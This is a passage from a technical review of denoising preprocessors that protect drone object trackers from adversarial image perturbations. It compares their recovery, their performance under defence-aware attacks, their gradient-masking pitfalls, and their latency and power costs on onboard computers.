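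The 512-pixel networks process about five times as many pixels as CMDN, so if the preprocessor is too slow, the input size is the first setting to reduce. A U-Net with a 256-pixel input would still cover the full-size search region of SiamRPN++.

The 2024 and 2025 U-Nets were trained on perturbations from fixed generators, which had been trained earlier to attack the unprotected tracker. A network may learn patterns specific to those generators, so its score against the same attacks is weak evidence of how it would perform against others. CMDN avoids this problem by training without attacks, and AADN avoids it by training against an attack that changes as the preprocessor does.

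All four networks were trained on general videos and pictures, not drone footage. An enlarged crop around a 15-pixel car is blurry, unlike most training images, so a preprocessor might add detail that was never there. But any fine pattern in such a crop must be artificial, because the camera could not have recorded it. The preprocessor could learn this if training also included crops shrunk to 60 pixels and then enlarged again, which requires no new data.

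### Removing a perturbation with the tracker's own gradients

RTAA, the iterative attack, has a counterpart that defends a tracker without any trained preprocessor. Jia, Ma and colleagues estimate the perturbation in each frame and subtract it. They reuse the attack's own loss, which is built from correct and false labels. The attack changes the image to raise this loss, and the defence changes it to lower the loss:

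$$I_{m+1} = I_m - \mathrm{clip}\big(\beta R_m,\, -\hat\alpha,\, \hat\alpha\big).$$

Here $R_m$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image after $m$ steps, $\beta$ scales it, and clipping keeps each step between $-\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\alpha$. The total change is at most 5 grey levels, half the attack's limit. On each new frame, the defence first subtracts part of the estimate from the previous frame, since successive perturbations are often similar.

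The method needs no training data, and Jia, Ma and colleagues applied it to five very different trackers, including two that update themselves during the video. It raised the success score of SiamRPN++ on UAV123 from 7% to 55% of its original value.

The defence's weak point is that the target's true position is unavailable, so it derives the labels it treats as correct from the box the tracker reported in the previous frame. As long as that box is right, the change to the image helps the tracker stay on the target. If the box has drifted onto a piece of road, the same procedure makes the road look more like the target.

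The defence also slightly improved the scores on most clean videos. Jia, Ma and colleagues explain this by natural perturbations such as sensor noise. A simpler explanation is that the procedure favours positions close to the previous box, where the target usually is in ordinary video.

Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the tracker. The attack has the same structure and is far too slow for live video, so the defence is unlikely to be practical on a drone. Unlike a preprocessor, the defence also needs the tracker's weights during flight.

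### Cleaning features instead of pixels

Some drones carry a thermal camera beside the colour camera, so an attacker has two images to alter when a tracker combines them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Feature Purification for Adversarially-Aware RGB-T Tracking*, argue that a U-Net in front of such a tracker is poorly suited to the problem because an attack may disturb only one of the images. Their method, SFPT, instead works on the tokens inside a transformer tracker.

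For training, an image-captioning model writes a sentence about the target, such as a person's clothing and actions, and a text encoder converts it into features. One small transformer module combines the text features and image tokens into a prompt, and another uses the prompt to correct the image tokens. At the 2nd, 6th and 12th layers of the tracker, a third module estimates how strongly the image is perturbed and gives the text more weight when the estimate is high. The loss does not compare this estimate with the actual strength of the perturbation, so the estimate may reflect something else that happens to help.

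The training attack uses the same two passes as AADN's. In each batch, Wang and colleagues perturb the colour image in some pairs and the thermal image in the rest. They freeze the parts of the tracker that predict the box, but they also train small adapters inside its image encoder. SFPT therefore modifies the tracker itself and cannot simply be placed in front of a closed system.

In the ablation, on the LasHeR benchmark with changes of one grey level, the complete method reached 70.4% precision. Precision fell to 66.2% without the text and 66.7% without the modules that weigh text against image. With only a U-Net as the defence it was 62.9%, lower than the undefended tracker's 65.2%, which suggests that the U-Net was a weak competitor. Even under attack, the complete method beat the ordinary tracker's 69.0% on clean video, so at least some of the gain must come from the additional modules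 and training rather than from removing perturbations.

The design is promising where an attacker can reach only one camera. Text may be less safe from manipulation than Wang and colleagues claim, because a model generates the descriptions from the images, and the prompt depends on image tokens that the attacker may have altered. The four test benchmarks are general colour and thermal videos. The tracker's 384 × 384 pixel search region produces 576 tokens in each image, more than twice as many as AVTrack processes for its search region, so a drone would need a smaller version.

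*Secure and robust UAV tracking systems* (Jia, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, keeps the 2025 preprocessor for Siamese trackers and develops a separate two-stage defence for transformer trackers on drones, which combines adaptive adjustment of the search region with image reconstruction. Adjusting the search region could address damage that no denoiser can repair. If an attack has already shrunk or displaced the tracker's box, the next crop may no longer contain the whole target, and cleaning the crop would not bring the missing part back.

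## Testing whether a denoising preprocessor really restores tracking

A recovery figure for a preprocessor means little until the reader knows which attack produced it and whether the network trained on that attack. A tester can work through five conditions, starting with the mildest:

1. Clean video, with and without the preprocessor.
2. Attacks that supplied its training images.
3. Attacks that played no part in its training.
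4. Trackers other than the one it trained with.
5. Defence-aware attacks, which the attacker computes through the preprocessor.

The 2025 study by Jia and colleagues covers the first four conditions for three Siamese trackers on UAVTrack112, UAV123 and UAVDT. The papers on AADN and CMDN provide the evidence for the fifth.

### Clean video

The preprocessor runs on every frame, so any harm it does to tracking on clean video lasts for the whole flight. With the 2025 U-Net, the largest loss of precision was for SiamAPN on UAV123, which fell from 0.765 to 0.728, a drop of 3.7 points or about 5%. SiamMask gained 2.8 points on UAVDT. That gain is probably due to chance, because the network learns only to reproduce the tracker's clean output, and some of the losses may be due to chance too.

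The other preprocessors cost SiamRPN++ similar amounts of precision:

| Preprocessor | UAV123, without → with | OTB100, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, 2025 | 0.790 → 0.773 | – |
| AADN, both crops | – | 0.905 → 0.850 |
| CMDN | 0.804 → 0.776 | 0.905 → 0.856 |
| LRR | 0.795 → 0.793 | 0.914 → 0.878 |

Denoising can also make a tracker fail more often on clean video, which these averages don't show. On clean videos from VOT2018, where the tracker restarts after each failure, CMDN raised the failure score of SiamRPN++ from 0.29 to 0.39 and AADN raised it to 0.51, while the average overlap during tracking hardly changed. A drone in flight gets no restart, so a tester should also measure time to failure on clean video.

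Switching the preprocessor on only during an attack would avoid this drawback, but it requires a reliable detector. Jia, Li and Yuan's 2024 detector caught 98.9% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 4.23%. If that rate applies to single frames, the detector would raise more than one false alarm per second on 30-frame-per-second video. It also compares each frame with its rebuilt version, so the preprocessor would have to run anyway.

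### Attacks that supplied the training images

Jia and colleagues trained their U-Net on Ad2Attack, CSA and TAP, then tested it on those three attacks and on SPARK. The table gives precision and success with the preprocessor as a percentage of the tracker's clean scores, averaged over the three benchmarks:

| Attack | SiamRPN++ | SiamAPN | SiamMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad2Attack | 95 / 93 | 96 / 93 | 97 / 94 |
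| CSA | 99 / 97 | 99 / 97 | 97 / 95 |
| TAP | 93 / 87 | 89 / 77 | 89 / 83 |
| SPARK (not in training) | 96 / 95 | 97 / 96 | 94 / 92 |

Over all four attacks, precision returned to 95.8% of its original value for SiamRPN++, 95.4% for SiamAPN and 94.2% for SiamMask. Success returned to between 90.6% and 93.2%.

Recovery was weakest against TAP, even though the training included it. It was lowest on UAVDT, the benchmark with the smallest vehicles, where success returned to only 71% of its clean value for SiamAPN and 75% for SiamMask. Precision, the more lenient measure for small targets, returned to 92% and 84% respectively.

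A percentage of the original score also flatters the preprocessor when the attack was weak. A more informative figure is the share of the loss that the preprocessor restored:

$$r = \frac{\text{defended} - \text{attacked}}{\text{clean} - \text{attacked}}.$$

On UAV123, the CSA attack lowered SiamAPN's precision from 0.765 to 0.717, and the preprocessor raised it to 0.741. That is 97% of the original score, but the preprocessor recovered only half of the precision lost to the attack. Ad2Attack lowered precision on the same videos to 0.248, and the preprocessor recovered 91% of that loss.

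Jia and colleagues also ran SiamRPN++ on a drone's computer, following a runner and a scooter rider. Under Ad2Attack, the tracker's overlap with the true box fell to zero, and the preprocessor restored it to about its original level. These are only two examples, and the preprocessor was trained on this attack, so they add little to the benchmark results.

### Attacks that played no part in the training

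Testing a defence only against the attack used to train it can make it look better than it is, because training on one attack can fail to help against others. As a baseline for their preprocessor, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *LRR*, retrained the SiamRPN++ tracker on images altered by the CSA attack. On UAV123, the tracker's precision rose from 46.5% to 74.2% under CSA but fell from 40.8% to 34.5% under SPARK.

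SPARK is the only attack in the 2025 study that the U-Net was not trained on. The U-Net handled it about as well as the attacks in its training, which is encouraging. But SPARK targets the tracker's outputs, as Ad2Attack and CSA do, so the result is only weak evidence of how the U-Net would handle an unfamiliar feature-level attack.

The 2024 U-Net may accidentally provide better evidence. Its scores suggest that Jia and colleagues tested the original network and not a retrained one, in which case it had not been trained on CSA, SPARK or TAP. With SiamRPN++, it restored precision to 98% of the clean value under CSA, 96% under SPARK and 84% under TAP, compared with 63% under TAP without a defence. If it was not retrained, it worked well against unseen attacks on the outputs but only moderately well against an unseen attack on the features.

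CMDN was trained without any attacked images, so every attack in its tests was new to it. On UAV123, the precision of SiamRPN++ with CMDN was 0.776 on clean video, 0.776 under CSA and 0.777 under Ad2Attack, so the attacks caused no loss beyond that caused by the preprocessor itself. On OTB100, however, Ad2Attack still lowered precision with CMDN from 0.856 to 0.636, so removing an attack's effect on one benchmark does not guarantee the same result on another.

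LRR was trained only on FGSM attacks computed against SiamRPN++. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested it against RTAA, the IoU attack, CSA and SPARK. With LRR, precision on UAV123 under these attacks was between 77.7% and 81.8%, compared with 79.5% on clean video without a defence. But their attacks may have been weak. In their tests, RTAA reduced the undefended tracker's precision on OTB100 to 32.7%, while the researchers who developed RTAA had reported 3.3%. An attack that reduces precision to 3.3% should be harder to undo.

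Using several frames is the main idea behind LRR, but it helped less than one might expect. Under RTAA on OTB100, the part of LRR that rebuilds the image restored SiamRPN++ to 84.9% precision with one frame and 85.9% with five. The extra frames helped more against the IoU attack, raising precision from 78.7% to 84.0%.

### A doubtful comparison with LRR

Jia and colleagues conclude that their U-Net matches LRR against attacks on the outputs and far surpasses it against TAP. These are the precision scores as a percentage of the clean scores, again averaged over the three benchmarks, with the U-Net first and LRR second:

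| Attack | SiamRPN++ | SiamAPN | SiamMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad2Attack | 95 / 83 | 96 / 73 | 97 / 84 |
| CSA | 99 / 95 | 99 / 93 | 97 / 97 |
| TAP | 93 / 67 | 89 / 43 | 89 / 69 |
| SPARK | 96 / 101 | 97 / 101 | 94 / 102 |

Against TAP, LRR was only about five points better than no defence for SiamRPN++ and SiamAPN. But the U-Net had trained on TAP, Ad2Attack and CSA, and LRR probably had not. Jia and colleagues mention retraining the 2024 U-Net but not LRR, for which Chen, Ren and colleagues had already published a trained model. SPARK was the only attack in the comparison new to both networks, and against it LRR did better than the U-Net with all three trackers on all three benchmarks.

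The results therefore show that a U-Net trained on an attack beats LRR trained on FGSM, but not that the U-Net's design is better. A fair comparison would train both on the same images and hold out one attack at a time. For example, both could be trained on Ad2Attack and CSA, then tested on TAP.

Scores above 100% may be due to chance, or LRR may sharpen blurred frames in a way that helps the tracker. A perturbation concentrated on the target may also leave a trace that marks the target's position after cleaning. To check for the trace, a tester can shift the perturbation sideways by a target's width before adding it. If the score then falls, the trace was helping the tracker.

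### Trackers other than SiamRPN++

Jia and colleagues used the same U-Net with SiamAPN and SiamMask without retraining it. Precision recovered almost as well as with SiamRPN++, except under TAP, where SiamAPN regained only 77% of its clean success score. SiamMask is an easy test because it shares its backbone with SiamRPN++, so the SiamAPN result is more useful.

*CMDN* goes further from the training tracker. Its precision scores on UAV123, with the share of the loss restored, are:

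| Tracker | Attack | Clean → attacked → defended | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | Ad2Attack | 0.804 → 0.501 → 0.777 | 91% |
| SiamAPN | Ad2Attack | 0.765 → 0.343 → 0.694 | 83% |
| HiFT | Ad2Attack | 0.787 → 0.399 → 0.652 | 65% |
| Aba-ViTrack | IoU attack | 0.864 → 0.805 → 0.832 | 46% |

CMDN's benefit shrinks as the tracker becomes less like SiamRPN++, though it remains large for SiamAPN and HiFT. The result for Aba-ViTrack, the only complete vision transformer in the table, is inconclusive. The attack lowered its score by only 6 points, and CMDN recovered all but 3 of them. CMDN lowers SiamRPN++'s score by about that much on clean video, so the remaining loss could come from CMDN itself. The paper doesn't report the clean-video score for Aba-ViTrack with CMDN that is needed to check this. The paper justifies using the IoU attack on the grounds that other attacks work less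 well on transformer trackers, but RTAA badly degraded AVTrack.

LRR raised the precision of ToMP-50, a tracker with a transformer on top of a ResNet-50 backbone, from 58.5% to 88.0% on UAV123 under RTAA. That is a strong result, but ToMP-50 begins with a convolutional network, unlike AVTrack and its relatives.

*CMDN* also claims, without data, that AADN is hard to transfer to transformer trackers. Wu, Yu and colleagues did not test AADN on a transformer tracker. They tried it on SiamRPN, SiamMask and OCEAN, always under the IoU attack, and precision rose by 2.4 to 3.5 points. These small gains are weak evidence either way, because the attack was mild and the table has no clean scores for comparison. The two papers share four authors, so the claim may rest on unpublished tests, but readers can't check it.

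### Attacks computed through the defence

In all the results so far, the attacker ignores the preprocessor. This is unrealistic for anyone who has a copy of the drone's software, since the copy would include the defence. A defence-aware attacker instead solves

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(z,\, D(s+\delta)),\, y\big),$$

where $D$ is the preprocessor, $F$ the tracker, $z$ the template, $s$ the search region and $y$ the box that the attacker treats as correct. The perturbation has to survive the cleaning and still mislead the tracker.

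Jia and colleagues don't describe an attack designed to get around the preprocessor, and neither do Chen, Ren and colleagues in their main experiments. Their scores therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the preprocessor.

The AADN and CMDN papers both include such tests. They join the preprocessor and SiamRPN++ into one network and retrain the perturbation generators against it. The table gives precision under CSA with the preprocessor cleaning both the template and search region. The AADN scores on UAV123 come from the CMDN paper.

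| Defence | Benchmark | No defence | Ordinary CSA | CSA retrained through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AADN | UAV123 | 0.327 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| CMDN | UAV123 | 0.327 | 0.776 | 0.759 |
| AADN | OTB100 | 0.471 | 0.777 | 0.573 |
| CMDN | OTB100 | 0.471 | 0.835 | 0.825 |

AADN's own results therefore give good support to *CMDN*'s other criticism, that AADN weakens under defence-aware attacks. On OTB100, AADN restored 71% of the precision lost to ordinary CSA but only 24% of that lost to the retrained version. In the same test, retraining DFA, another generator, lowered precision from 0.821 to 0.630. On LaSOT, success was 0.496 on clean video, 0.337 under ordinary CSA and 0.221 under retrained CSA. The loss on UAV123 was much smaller, which suggests that this test also needs more than one benchmark.

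AADN probably reduced how often SiamRPN++ lost its target on VOT2018 when the search region was attacked, although Wu, Yu and colleagues report an increase. They give a failure score of 1.573 with AADN on the search region and 1.147 with no defence, and explain the difference as a trade-off. But their table seems to have swapped the undefended scores for attacks on the template and on the search region. *CMDN* lists 1.147 for the template and 2.074 for the search region, so a score of 1.573 with AADN would be an improvement.

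On UAV123 and OTB100, retraining CSA and Ad2Attack through CMDN lowered precision by at most 2.9 points more than the ordinary attacks did. This is the best published result of its kind for a drone tracker, but there are reasons to treat it cautiously. Neither paper gives a pixel limit for the retrained generators or the size of their perturbations, so the attacks might have been weak only because the perturbations were small. The generators also produce each pattern in a single pass and cannot correct it, and neither team ran an iterative attack such as RTAA or SPARK through the defence.

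The third reason is that some defence-aware attacks did less damage than the ordinary ones. With CMDN on UAV123, precision was 0.749 under the ordinary IoU attack and 0.757 under the defence-aware one. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the best defence-aware attack cannot be weaker. *CMDN* explains that the attack finds its perturbation on cleaned images and then adds it to uncleaned ones, where part of the effect disappears. A correct test would avoid this mismatch by adding every trial change before the preprocessor and running the whole system as the drone does.

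### How a defence can hide its gradients

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the tracker's error. With a preprocessor in the way, that gradient is

$$\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L} = J_D^{\top}\, \nabla_{r}\mathcal{L}, \qquad r = D(s+\delta),$$

where $J_D$ holds the derivatives of the preprocessor's output with respect to its input pixels. If $J_D$ is zero or random, the attacker has no useful direction to follow and the attack fails. Damaging perturbations may still exist, and a different search could find them.

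The simplest example is a preprocessor that rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 8 grey levels. A tiny change almost never alters the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack makes no progress. Yet raising a pixel from 123 to 125 changes the output from 120 to 128, so the defence makes the attack look harmless while amplifying a change of 2 levels to 8. Software can also block the gradient by accident if it saves the rebuilt crop as an 8-bit image before passing it to the tracker.

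The AADN and CMDN papers both cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that examined this problem in defences for image classifiers.

CMDN's random masks are a different possible source of trouble. CMDN hides 98 of 196 patches at a time, which allows more than $10^{57}$ masks, and each mask gives a somewhat different gradient. An attacker who uses the gradient from one mask is optimising against a mask that will not be used again. Retraining a generator should average out much of this randomness, provided the training draws new masks for each image. An attack on a single frame has to average the gradients over many masks explicitly.

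AADN has no random parts, but it was trained against a single-step gradient attack. Work on image classifiers has found that such training can produce networks that resist single-step attacks but fail against multi-step ones. The U-Nets by Jia and colleagues use only ordinary differentiable operations, so a tester could attack them directly. AADN lost 20 points on OTB100 even though it was trained on attacks computed through it. The U-Nets were not trained this way, so they may well lose more.

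### Checks on a defence-aware attack

A tester should distrust a good defence-aware result until the attack has passed these checks:

1. Differentiate through the whole system, including the resizing before and after the preprocessor. To verify the gradient, move the image slightly in some direction and compare the measured change in the error with the predicted one. Where the software rounds values, keep the rounding in the forward pass and treat it as if it changed nothing in the backward pass.
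2. For CMDN, average the gradient over $K$ random masks at each step:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}\big(F(z,\, D_{M_k}(s+\delta)),\, y\big).$$

Averaging over $K$ masks divides the random part by $\sqrt{K}$, so 25 masks reduce it to a fifth. The final score should come from new masks. Averaging over ten masks would lengthen RTAA's one-hour run on DTB70 to at least ten hours.

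3. Raise the budget until tracking fails, for example from 4 grey levels to 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. At 128 levels, the attacker can turn every search region into uniform grey, so the tracker should do no better than it does on grey images. If its score levels off well above that, the attack is faulty.
4. Use more iterations, such as 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, and start from several random perturbations. The result is credible once further steps stop lowering the score.
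5. Run attacks that need no gradient through the defence, such as the IoU attack, and also perturbations computed on the unprotected tracker. If either does more damage than the gradient attack at the same budget, the gradient is misleading.

An evaluation should report the lowest score for each video across all these attacks, since a real attacker would choose whichever works best. For a retrained generator, that means using the strongest of several training runs.

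The defended tracker should also set its own crops throughout the run. If the tester takes the crops from the clean run, the target starts near the centre of every crop, and errors cannot accumulate.

### Layer-skipping trackers

The published tests of AADN, CMDN, LRR and the U-Nets by Jia and colleagues do not cover the path-inversion attack, or the trackers AVTrack, SGLATrack and LGTrack. Liang and colleagues did not test a preprocessor either. The closest test paired CMDN with Aba-ViTrack, which saves computation by processing fewer tokens when it can. That test used the IoU attack, which does not target the tracker's decisions about how many tokens to process, so it does not show how well CMDN would work against an attack that does.

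A preprocessor might help AVTrack a good deal. Most of the damage depends on the perturbation flipping gates and so changing the route, so the preprocessor would only need to remove enough of the perturbation to prevent those flips. However, the errors it adds to clean images could also flip gates.

A tester can check whether the preprocessor restores tracking by running AVTrack with and without it on clean and attacked video and recording every gate. Without a defence, path inversion flipped an average of 56.5% of the gates on DTB70. If the preprocessor lowers that share without flipping many gates on clean video, the next step is to retrain the path-inversion generator through it. The gates' logits are differentiable, so gradients of the path loss can pass through the preprocessor like those of any other loss.

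## What a denoising preprocessor costs on the drone's computer

A denoising preprocessor runs on every frame, so it slows the tracker throughout every flight, whether or not anyone attacks. Researchers have measured this cost on two drone computers and on a desktop graphics card:

| Preprocessor | Tracker | Hardware | Frames/s, without → with | Added time per frame (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, 2025 | SiamRPN++ | Jetson AGX Xavier | 40 → 12 | 58 |
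| LRR | SiamRPN++ | Jetson AGX Xavier | 40 → about 12 | 61 |
| CMDN | SiamAPN | Jetson Orin, 25 W mode | 65 → 27 | 22 |
| AADN | SiamRPN++ | Desktop, probably RTX 3090 | 107 → 68 | 5.4 |
| CMDN | SiamRPN++ | Desktop, RTX 3090 | 107 → about 55 | 8.8 |
| LRR | SiamRPN++ | Desktop, RTX 3090 | 107 → about 26 | 29 |

The Jetson AGX Xavier figures come from Jia and colleagues, who ran their 2025 U-Net on a drone. For LRR, they report only the percentage increase in time per frame, which was 243%, compared with 233% for the U-Net. The other figures for CMDN and LRR are from *CMDN*, and those for AADN are from Wu, Yu and colleagues.

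Wu, Yu and colleagues report that AADN takes 5 milliseconds per frame but do not say which machine they timed it on. The only hardware they name is the desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 3090 that they used for training. *CMDN*, by some of the same researchers, names the same card, and both papers report 9.35 milliseconds for SiamRPN++ without a defence. The 5 milliseconds were therefore almost certainly measured on a desktop computer.

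SiamAPN takes about 5.5 times as long per frame on a Jetson AGX Xavier as on an older desktop graphics card. If AADN slowed by the same factor, it would take about 30 milliseconds per frame, and adding it would slow SiamRPN++ on the Xavier from 40 frames per second to about 18.

### Why the figures do not rank the defences

CMDN added 22 milliseconds on the Orin and the U-Net added 58 on the Xavier, but these times are not directly comparable because the Orin is a newer and faster board. SiamAPN ran at 65 frames per second on the Orin, whereas the AVTrack researchers measured it at 35 on the Xavier. If CMDN slowed down by the same factor, it would add about 40 milliseconds on the Xavier, and the U-Net's delay would be about 1.5 times as long as CMDN's rather than 2.7 times.

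The overhead percentages are also hard to compare, because they depend on how fast the tracker runs. Adding 58 milliseconds lengthens the frame time by 233% for a tracker that needs 25 milliseconds per frame, but by only 117% for one that needs 50.

Software and power settings also affect the results. Jia and colleagues don't state the Xavier's power mode, although the board has several that differ in speed. *PVT++* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a study of delays in drone tracking, lists SiamRPN++ with the small MobileNet backbone at about 22 frames per second on its robotic platform. Jia and colleagues measured 40 frames per second, apparently with the much larger ResNet-50.

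It is unclear whether Ad2Attack was running on the same computer during the timing in either drone test. The attack takes about 14 milliseconds per frame on a Xavier, so if the measured 12 frames per second includes it, the U-Net takes about 44 milliseconds per frame rather than 58.

The desktop figures are easier to compare because all three defences ran with the same tracker and almost certainly on the same card. AADN was the fastest and LRR by far the slowest. But the U-Net by Jia and colleagues was not included, and the speed ranking may differ on a Jetson.

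To rank the candidates, a tester has to run each one on the drone's own computer, with the same tracker and a fixed power mode, while the camera and flight software are running. The timing should cover everything from the arrival of the camera frame to the finished box, including cropping, resizing and copying data. The test should last long enough for the board to warm up, because a hot board may lower its clock speed. It also helps to report the time that 99% of frames stay under, since one slow frame can make the tracker skip the next.

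### Power

*CMDN* is the only one of these papers with power measurements. The drone's computer drew 8.3 watts with only the camera and essential software running, 14.6 watts with SiamAPN added, and 24.9 watts with both SiamAPN and CMDN. The processor and graphics unit account for 82.5% of the increase from adding CMDN.

The defence adds about 10 watts to the drone's power draw. This would shorten the flight by about 5% on a drone that draws 200 watts in flight, and by about 17% on a small drone that draws 50 watts.

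The 24.9-watt draw is also almost at the limit of the board's 25-watt mode. A Jetson lowers its clock speed when it reaches its power limit, so the limit may have held the system to 27 frames per second. The system might run faster on a board that allows a higher limit. It would almost certainly run slower in a 15-watt mode, since the tracker alone already draws nearly 15 watts.

### Where the time goes

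The U-Net and its resizing steps take 70% of the 83 milliseconds per frame on the Xavier, so replacing SiamRPN++ with a faster tracker would help very little. With AVTrack, which needs about 24 milliseconds on the same type of board, the total would still be about 82 milliseconds.

To keep up with a camera at 30 frames per second, the tracker and the preprocessor together have 33.3 milliseconds per frame. SiamRPN++ leaves 8.3 milliseconds for the preprocessor, so the U-Net would have to run seven times as fast. SiamAPN leaves 17.9 milliseconds on the Orin, so CMDN would only have to run about 1.2 times as fast. The *CMDN* paper calls 27 frames per second sufficient for real-time tracking, but that is slightly too slow for a standard 30 fps camera.

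#### Smaller inputs

The obvious way to save time is to shrink the U-Net's input, which is 512 × 512 pixels, about four times as many as the 255 × 255 search region of SiamRPN++. The arithmetic in a convolutional network grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so a 256 × 256 input would need about a quarter as much. If the running time fell by the same factor, the U-Net would take about 15 milliseconds and the whole system 40, or 25 frames per second. The network would need to be retrained at the new size and tested again against the same attacks.

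Small targets would allow a larger saving. A 128 × 128 input would keep all the detail in the 60 × 60 camera pixels around a 15-pixel car, and the same is true for targets up to about 32 pixels wide. A tracker could switch to a 256-pixel version for larger targets. Nobody has published a test of such a design. Running time would probably fall by a smaller percentage than the amount of arithmetic, because starting each layer on the graphics unit takes a fixed amount of time.

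CMDN would benefit less from a smaller input. In its present 224 × 224 pixel input, a square target covers roughly 12 patches. At 128 × 128 the target would cover only about four, and because the network hides half of them in each pass, it would have to rebuild two patches from the other two.

Running the network itself takes up most of CMDN's time. CMDN uses ViT-B/16, a standard transformer with 12 layers and 768 channels per token, and runs it twice per frame, once for each half of the image. Halving the number of channels would cut most of the arithmetic to about a quarter. The *CMDN* paper suggests using lighter networks and removing unimportant layers as future work.

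#### Lower precision and compiled inference

Two other methods can speed up the network without changing its design. The first is to replace the 32-bit numbers that neural networks normally use with 16-bit numbers or 8-bit integers, which many graphics units process faster. The second is to use a compiler such as Nvidia's TensorRT, which can merge layers and choose the fastest routine for each one on a given board.

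None of the papers on these preprocessors measures the effect of either remedy. Jia and colleagues say their prototype could be made more efficient and cite a benchmark of deep-learning models on the Jetson Nano, a smaller board. It is unclear whether their 12 frames per second already include such optimisations, so a tester should not assume that these would add further speed.

Using 16-bit arithmetic halves the size of the numbers, which could be expected to roughly double the U-Net's speed at best. With that speedup and a 256-pixel input, the U-Net would take about 7 milliseconds instead of 58, just within the 8.3 milliseconds left after SiamRPN++ runs. Neither change would be enough alone.

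Converting the preprocessor to 8-bit integers is riskier because it has to remove changes of a few grey levels, and rounding inside the network introduces errors that may be of similar size. The tester would have to repeat the clean-video and attack tests with the converted network. Rounding also blocks gradients, so a defence-aware attack needs the workaround for rounded values. Without it, the converted network may look more robust than it is.

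### A 15-pixel car at 12 frames per second

The slower frame rate affects tracking in a way that benchmark scores normally don't show. A target that moves 250 pixels per second in the image shifts by about 8 pixels between frames at 30 frames per second, and by about 21 pixels at 12 frames per second. For a 15-pixel car, the search region reaches only 30 pixels from its centre.

At 21 pixels the car is still inside the crop, but its far edge is less than 2 pixels from the border. If the last box is off by 2 pixels in the wrong direction, the crop cuts off part of the car, and if it is off by 10, the car's centre falls outside. The tracker also gives more weight to the centre of the crop, which works against a target so close to the edge.

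Some jumps are larger than the average, because the camera delivers whole frames. At 83 milliseconds per frame, the tracker finishes two and a half camera frames after it starts. It then takes the latest frame, so it processes frames 0, 2, 5, 7, 10 and so on. Every other gap lasts three camera frames, or 100 milliseconds, in which the car moves 25 pixels.

These jumps limit how fast the car can move before its centre leaves the search region. Even with a perfect last box, the limit is 900 pixels per second if the tracker processes every frame, but 300 if it processes only every third frame. SiamAPN with CMDN takes 37 milliseconds per frame, so it skips about one camera frame in ten. When it skips a frame, the limit drops to 450 pixels per second.

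The camera mostly determines how often a target reaches such speeds. If a 4.5-metre car appears 15 pixels long, each metre on the ground covers about 3.3 pixels, and a car driving at 50 kilometres per hour moves only about 46 pixels per second. At 12 frames per second, that is a harmless 4 pixels per frame. A person is smaller, so 15 pixels cover less ground, and a runner who appears 15 pixels wide could move about 150 pixels per second.

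Turning the camera shifts the image much faster. If its view covers 80 degrees across 1,280 pixels, a turn of 16 degrees per second shifts the image by about 250 pixels per second. A turn of 45 degrees per second shifts it by 720, enough for the tracker to lose the car at 12 frames per second but not at 30. A gimbal can compensate for much of the drone's rotation, so a slow preprocessor matters most on drones with a fixed camera and in sharp manoeuvres.

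### Latency-aware evaluation

Ordinary benchmarks wait for the tracker to finish before they show it the next frame, so a tracker at 12 frames per second can score as well as one at 100. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Visual Tracking*, introduced an evaluation that does not wait. It plays the video at 30 frames per second, and the tracker processes the latest frame whenever it is free. In each frame $i$, the evaluation uses the newest box that is ready at that moment, which comes from frame

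$$\psi(i) = \max\{\, j : t_j^{\text{done}} \le t_i \,\},$$

where $t_i$ is the time at which the camera delivers frame $i$ and $t_j^{\text{done}}$ is the time at which the tracker finishes frame $j$. The evaluation compares this box with the true box in frame $i$. Even a fast tracker is therefore at least one frame behind.

Li, Li and colleagues tested eight trackers in this way on a Jetson AGX Xavier, with videos from DTB70, UAVDT and UAV123. Accuracy was considerably lower than in the ordinary evaluation, especially for the slow trackers.

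The same rule shows what a preprocessor does to the target moving at 250 pixels per second. The table assumes a 15-pixel car and a tracker that makes no mistakes at all on the frames it processes:

| System | Time per frame (ms) | Age of the newest box (frames) | Resulting error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++, Xavier | 25 | 1 | 8 |
| SiamAPN with CMDN, Orin | 37 | 2 to 3 | 17 to 25 |
| SiamRPN++ with the U-Net, Xavier | 83 | 3 to 5 | 25 to 42 |

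SiamRPN++ alone would score full precision on this car, with an overlap of about 0.29. With the U-Net, the error is always more than 20 pixels and more than the car's width, so precision and success would both be zero. The tracker with the U-Net could match the undefended tracker on an ordinary benchmark and still be unable to follow this car in flight.

SiamAPN with CMDN is only slightly too slow for the camera, but its boxes are twice as old as those of the tracker alone. Once the time per frame exceeds 33.3 milliseconds, the result always arrives after the next camera frame. Measured in camera frames, a preprocessor that raises the total from 20 to 32 milliseconds adds no delay, but one that raises it from 32 to 35 adds a whole frame.

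The evaluation by Li, Li and colleagues cannot distinguish between trackers that are faster than the camera, because all of them are exactly one frame behind. The later study *PVT++*, by Li, Huang and colleagues, therefore also accepts a box that arrives up to a share $\sigma$ of a frame late, and tests several values of $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. A tracker that needs 25 milliseconds counts as on time once $\sigma$ reaches 0.75, and one that needs 30 milliseconds once it reaches 0.9. This method suits a comparison of fast preprocessors.

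A tester without the software for either evaluation can get a rough idea from UAV123@10fps, a copy of UAV123 reduced to 10 frames per second, which is close to the U-Net's 12. The difference between the tracker's clean scores on the two versions shows roughly how much accuracy the tracker loses when the target moves further between frames, but it doesn't include the harm done by outdated boxes.

Published recovery figures come from ordinary benchmark runs, so they do not include any of this overhead. Jia and colleagues don't say whether the tracker in their drone tests skipped frames, as it would in flight, or processed every frame of a recording.

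### Predicting where the target will be

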